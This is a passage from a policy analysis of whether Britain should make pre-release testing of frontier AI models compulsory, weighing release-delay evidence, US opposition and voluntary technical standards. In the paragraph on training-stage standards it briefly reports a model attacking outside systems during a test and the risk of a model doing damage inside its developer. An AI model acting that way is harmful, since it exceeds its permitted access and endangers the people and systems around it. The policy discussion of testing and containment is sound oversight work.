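Congress has not passed a testing law either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major federal proposals in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If one of these became law, American officials would find it harder to object to compulsory testing in principle. They might also gain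 a statutory right to test first, and AISI could again have to wait for them to finish.

### Arguments for a British duty

The simplest argument for a British legal duty is that a company would know the penalty for refusing. Under the voluntary system, it has to guess how ministers would react, and a single television interview can change its guess. A legal duty would also remain in force after a change of chief executive or prime minister.

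A legal duty would also treat competitors alike. At present, a developer that waits two weeks for AISI's results may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. If both had to wait, neither would gain by skipping the tests, and a company that privately wanted them could have them without being at a disadvantage.

A legal duty to provide access would also let AISI report more bluntly, because developers could no longer respond to an unwelcome result by withholding their next model. Outsiders would then have more reason to believe AISI's reassuring findings. This may be the best argument for a duty even if every leading developer is cooperating, because records of access don't show how much influence AISI loses by being tactful.

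Metreweli compared the testing of AI models to the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and extended the idea to open-weight models. The case for testing these before release is particularly strong, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, over which a British regulator would have little power.

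Metreweli also compared the £80 million a year that Britain spends on AISI with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much. No likely increase in AISI's budget would close that gap. She used the comparison to ask developers for more support, but it is also an argument for legal powers, because a right to see models costs far less than trying to keep up with the companies that build them.

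The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants developers to have a duty to prevent harm. A company that could be liable for an accident would have its own reason to want skilled testers to find faults before release, so the duty would raise b as well as the penalty for refusing. The company might still hire a private firm, and it might prefer one that kept its findings confidential.

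A legal duty to test would have to define what counts as the model. eWeek asks whether a test should cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to run programs. An agent can do things that the base model cannot, and a developer may change its tools every few weeks. Requiring tests for every change would delay trivial updates, but requiring them only for new base models would miss some of the riskiest products.

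### Would companies keep their models out of Britain?

The best evidence on Reynolds' objection comes from GovAI, whose researchers examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. 11% of them came out later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in Britain. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation.

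Companies therefore keep products out of markets with burdensome rules, and Smith uses the same percentages to argue against the British clause. But the main regulatory barrier was data protection law, particularly its rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act or other rules had delayed releases. Delays also became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no public release came late to either market.

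The delays seldom involved the best models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although software developers there could use it from the start. Meta had the highest rate of delays of any company, at about 15% in Britain and 26% in the EU.

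This evidence does not show what a testing duty would do, since the AI Act was not enforceable at any time in the study. Compulsory tests before release might cause delays that data protection law does not. The figures do suggest that companies are unlikely to withdraw a leading product outright if the burden is modest. Parliament could keep it modest by giving AISI a deadline, such as 14 days from receiving a model, and letting the company launch on schedule if AISI missed it.

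Reynolds argues more convincingly that withdrawing a model would harm Britain itself. Criminals abroad could still use the model against British targets, but British defenders could not use it to protect them. The government depends on such models too. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Companies know that ministers would hesitate to ban a product that was fixing the government's own systems.

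A threat to exclude a company is less credible than a threat to fine it, because Britain can collect a fine without losing access to the company's model. A moderate fine that companies expect ministers to impose would probably give AISI more influence than a ban they doubt ministers would use.

### Would companies share less?

A second objection is that companies would hand over what the law required and nothing more. AISI's most productive work with OpenAI and Anthropic involved weekly meetings, special configurations and engineers who explained how the safeguards worked. That kind of cooperation is difficult to require by statute. A resentful company could deliver a model on the last permitted day, with little documentation, and answer questions through its lawyers.

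AI companies' reluctance to share models with the EU's AI Office suggests that the worry is justified, as does Short and Toffel's result about explicit threats. In the United States, however, Anthropic offered government testers its own staff and computing power within weeks of a government order that had stopped its sales. A company may try harder to please a government it fears, at least when that government can seriously harm it.

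Parliament could limit the problem by requiring only the basics, such as a near-final model, a minimum testing period and a version with reduced safeguards. Deeper cooperation would remain voluntary. AISI would keep some access to a hostile company's models, and a friendly company would have no obvious reason to stop its weekly meetings. But companies might come to treat the legal minimum as the normal amount. This seems a more serious objection than withdrawal from the market, because AISI's best findings owed so much to voluntary help.

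### Would Washington take the companies' side?

Instead of leaving Britain or obstructing AISI, an American developer could ask its own government to object, and the government might be sympathetic. Butcher reports that Trump wants American developers largely to police themselves and presided over the signing of a self-regulation agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI, and it is unlikely to be more tolerant of regulation by a foreign country.

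A British duty could therefore reduce the access it was meant to secure. If a company is mildly reluctant and the US government is indifferent, a penalty restores access. But if the penalty leads the US government to forbid the transfer, the company moves from the third row of the table to the fourth, and AISI loses a model it might have got through a voluntary request.

Ministers could reduce this risk when they draft the duty. They could allow AISI to accept the American centre's results for some tests, or start AISI's testing period when the US review ends. The first option would make Britain's testing less independent and the second would delay it, but either would give the US government less to object to.

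They could also act with other countries. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that Europe could shape how companies release models through trade and the pull of its market, which CEPS calls the world's largest regulatory market. An American developer could leave a market of 70 million people much more easily than the combined market of Britain and the EU, which has over 500 million. Britain's own plan is the Manchester Compact, a set of AI safety commitments that it hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States belongs to the G20, so an agreement there would need American consent, but it could remove the American objection rather than outweigh it.

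A British duty is therefore mainly insurance against reluctant companies, and would have done little about the interruption of September 2026.

### Technical standards as a middle course

AISI made a less confrontational proposal on 12 October, the day of Narayan's statement. It set out the practices and controls it considered most urgent and offered to develop them with industry, as best practice that could later inform formal standards. It said explicitly that it did not want to impose requirements. AISI argued that models were improving faster than several of the practices for managing their risks, and that dangers now emerge earlier, during a model's development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described the proposals as technical guidance on gaps in training and evaluation.

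The attention to training matters because a duty that applied only before release would come too late for some risks. A model can attack outside systems during a test, as AISI learned in July, or do damage inside the company that built it. A standard could cover monitoring and containment from the first training run.

At least one developer has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks before AISI's proposals, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. However, OpenAI is drafting its own framework for these practices, and a company that writes the rules and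 judges its own compliance has given up little control. AISI could independently judge whether the evidence was good enough.

By itself, a standard leaves p × s at zero. It gains force when someone with power over the company acts on it. A government department could buy only models that meet the standard, an insurer could charge more to cover models that do not, or a court could treat the standard as evidence of reasonable care. The EU system already works partly in this way, since developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

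A standard can only have this effect if it is specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. Asking for "appropriate access" would change little. If the standard instead required ten working days of testing by two independent teams, using a version of the model with reduced safeguards, a company would have much less room to claim compliance without cooperating, though such a standard would also be harder to agree on.

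A standard would provoke Washington less than a British law because American testers could carry out the checks. AISI says that joint work with partners, including the American centre, informed its proposals. But a company tested by Americans could meet the standard without ever showing AISI a model. Britain might therefore influence how developers everywhere test their systems and still learn about a dangerous model no earlier than the public does.

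Developers would help write the standard, which would make it realistic but could let them require only what they already do. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, illustrates the risk, since its members improved less than other chemical companies. Real penalties might have changed that, but AISI has said it is not seeking them.

Standards would give AISI more influence if ministers remained visibly willing to make them compulsory. A finished standard would also make the threat of legislation more believable. One reason to doubt that Britain will legislate soon is that there is no agreement on what a testing law should require, and Parliament could adopt a finished standard in a short bill.
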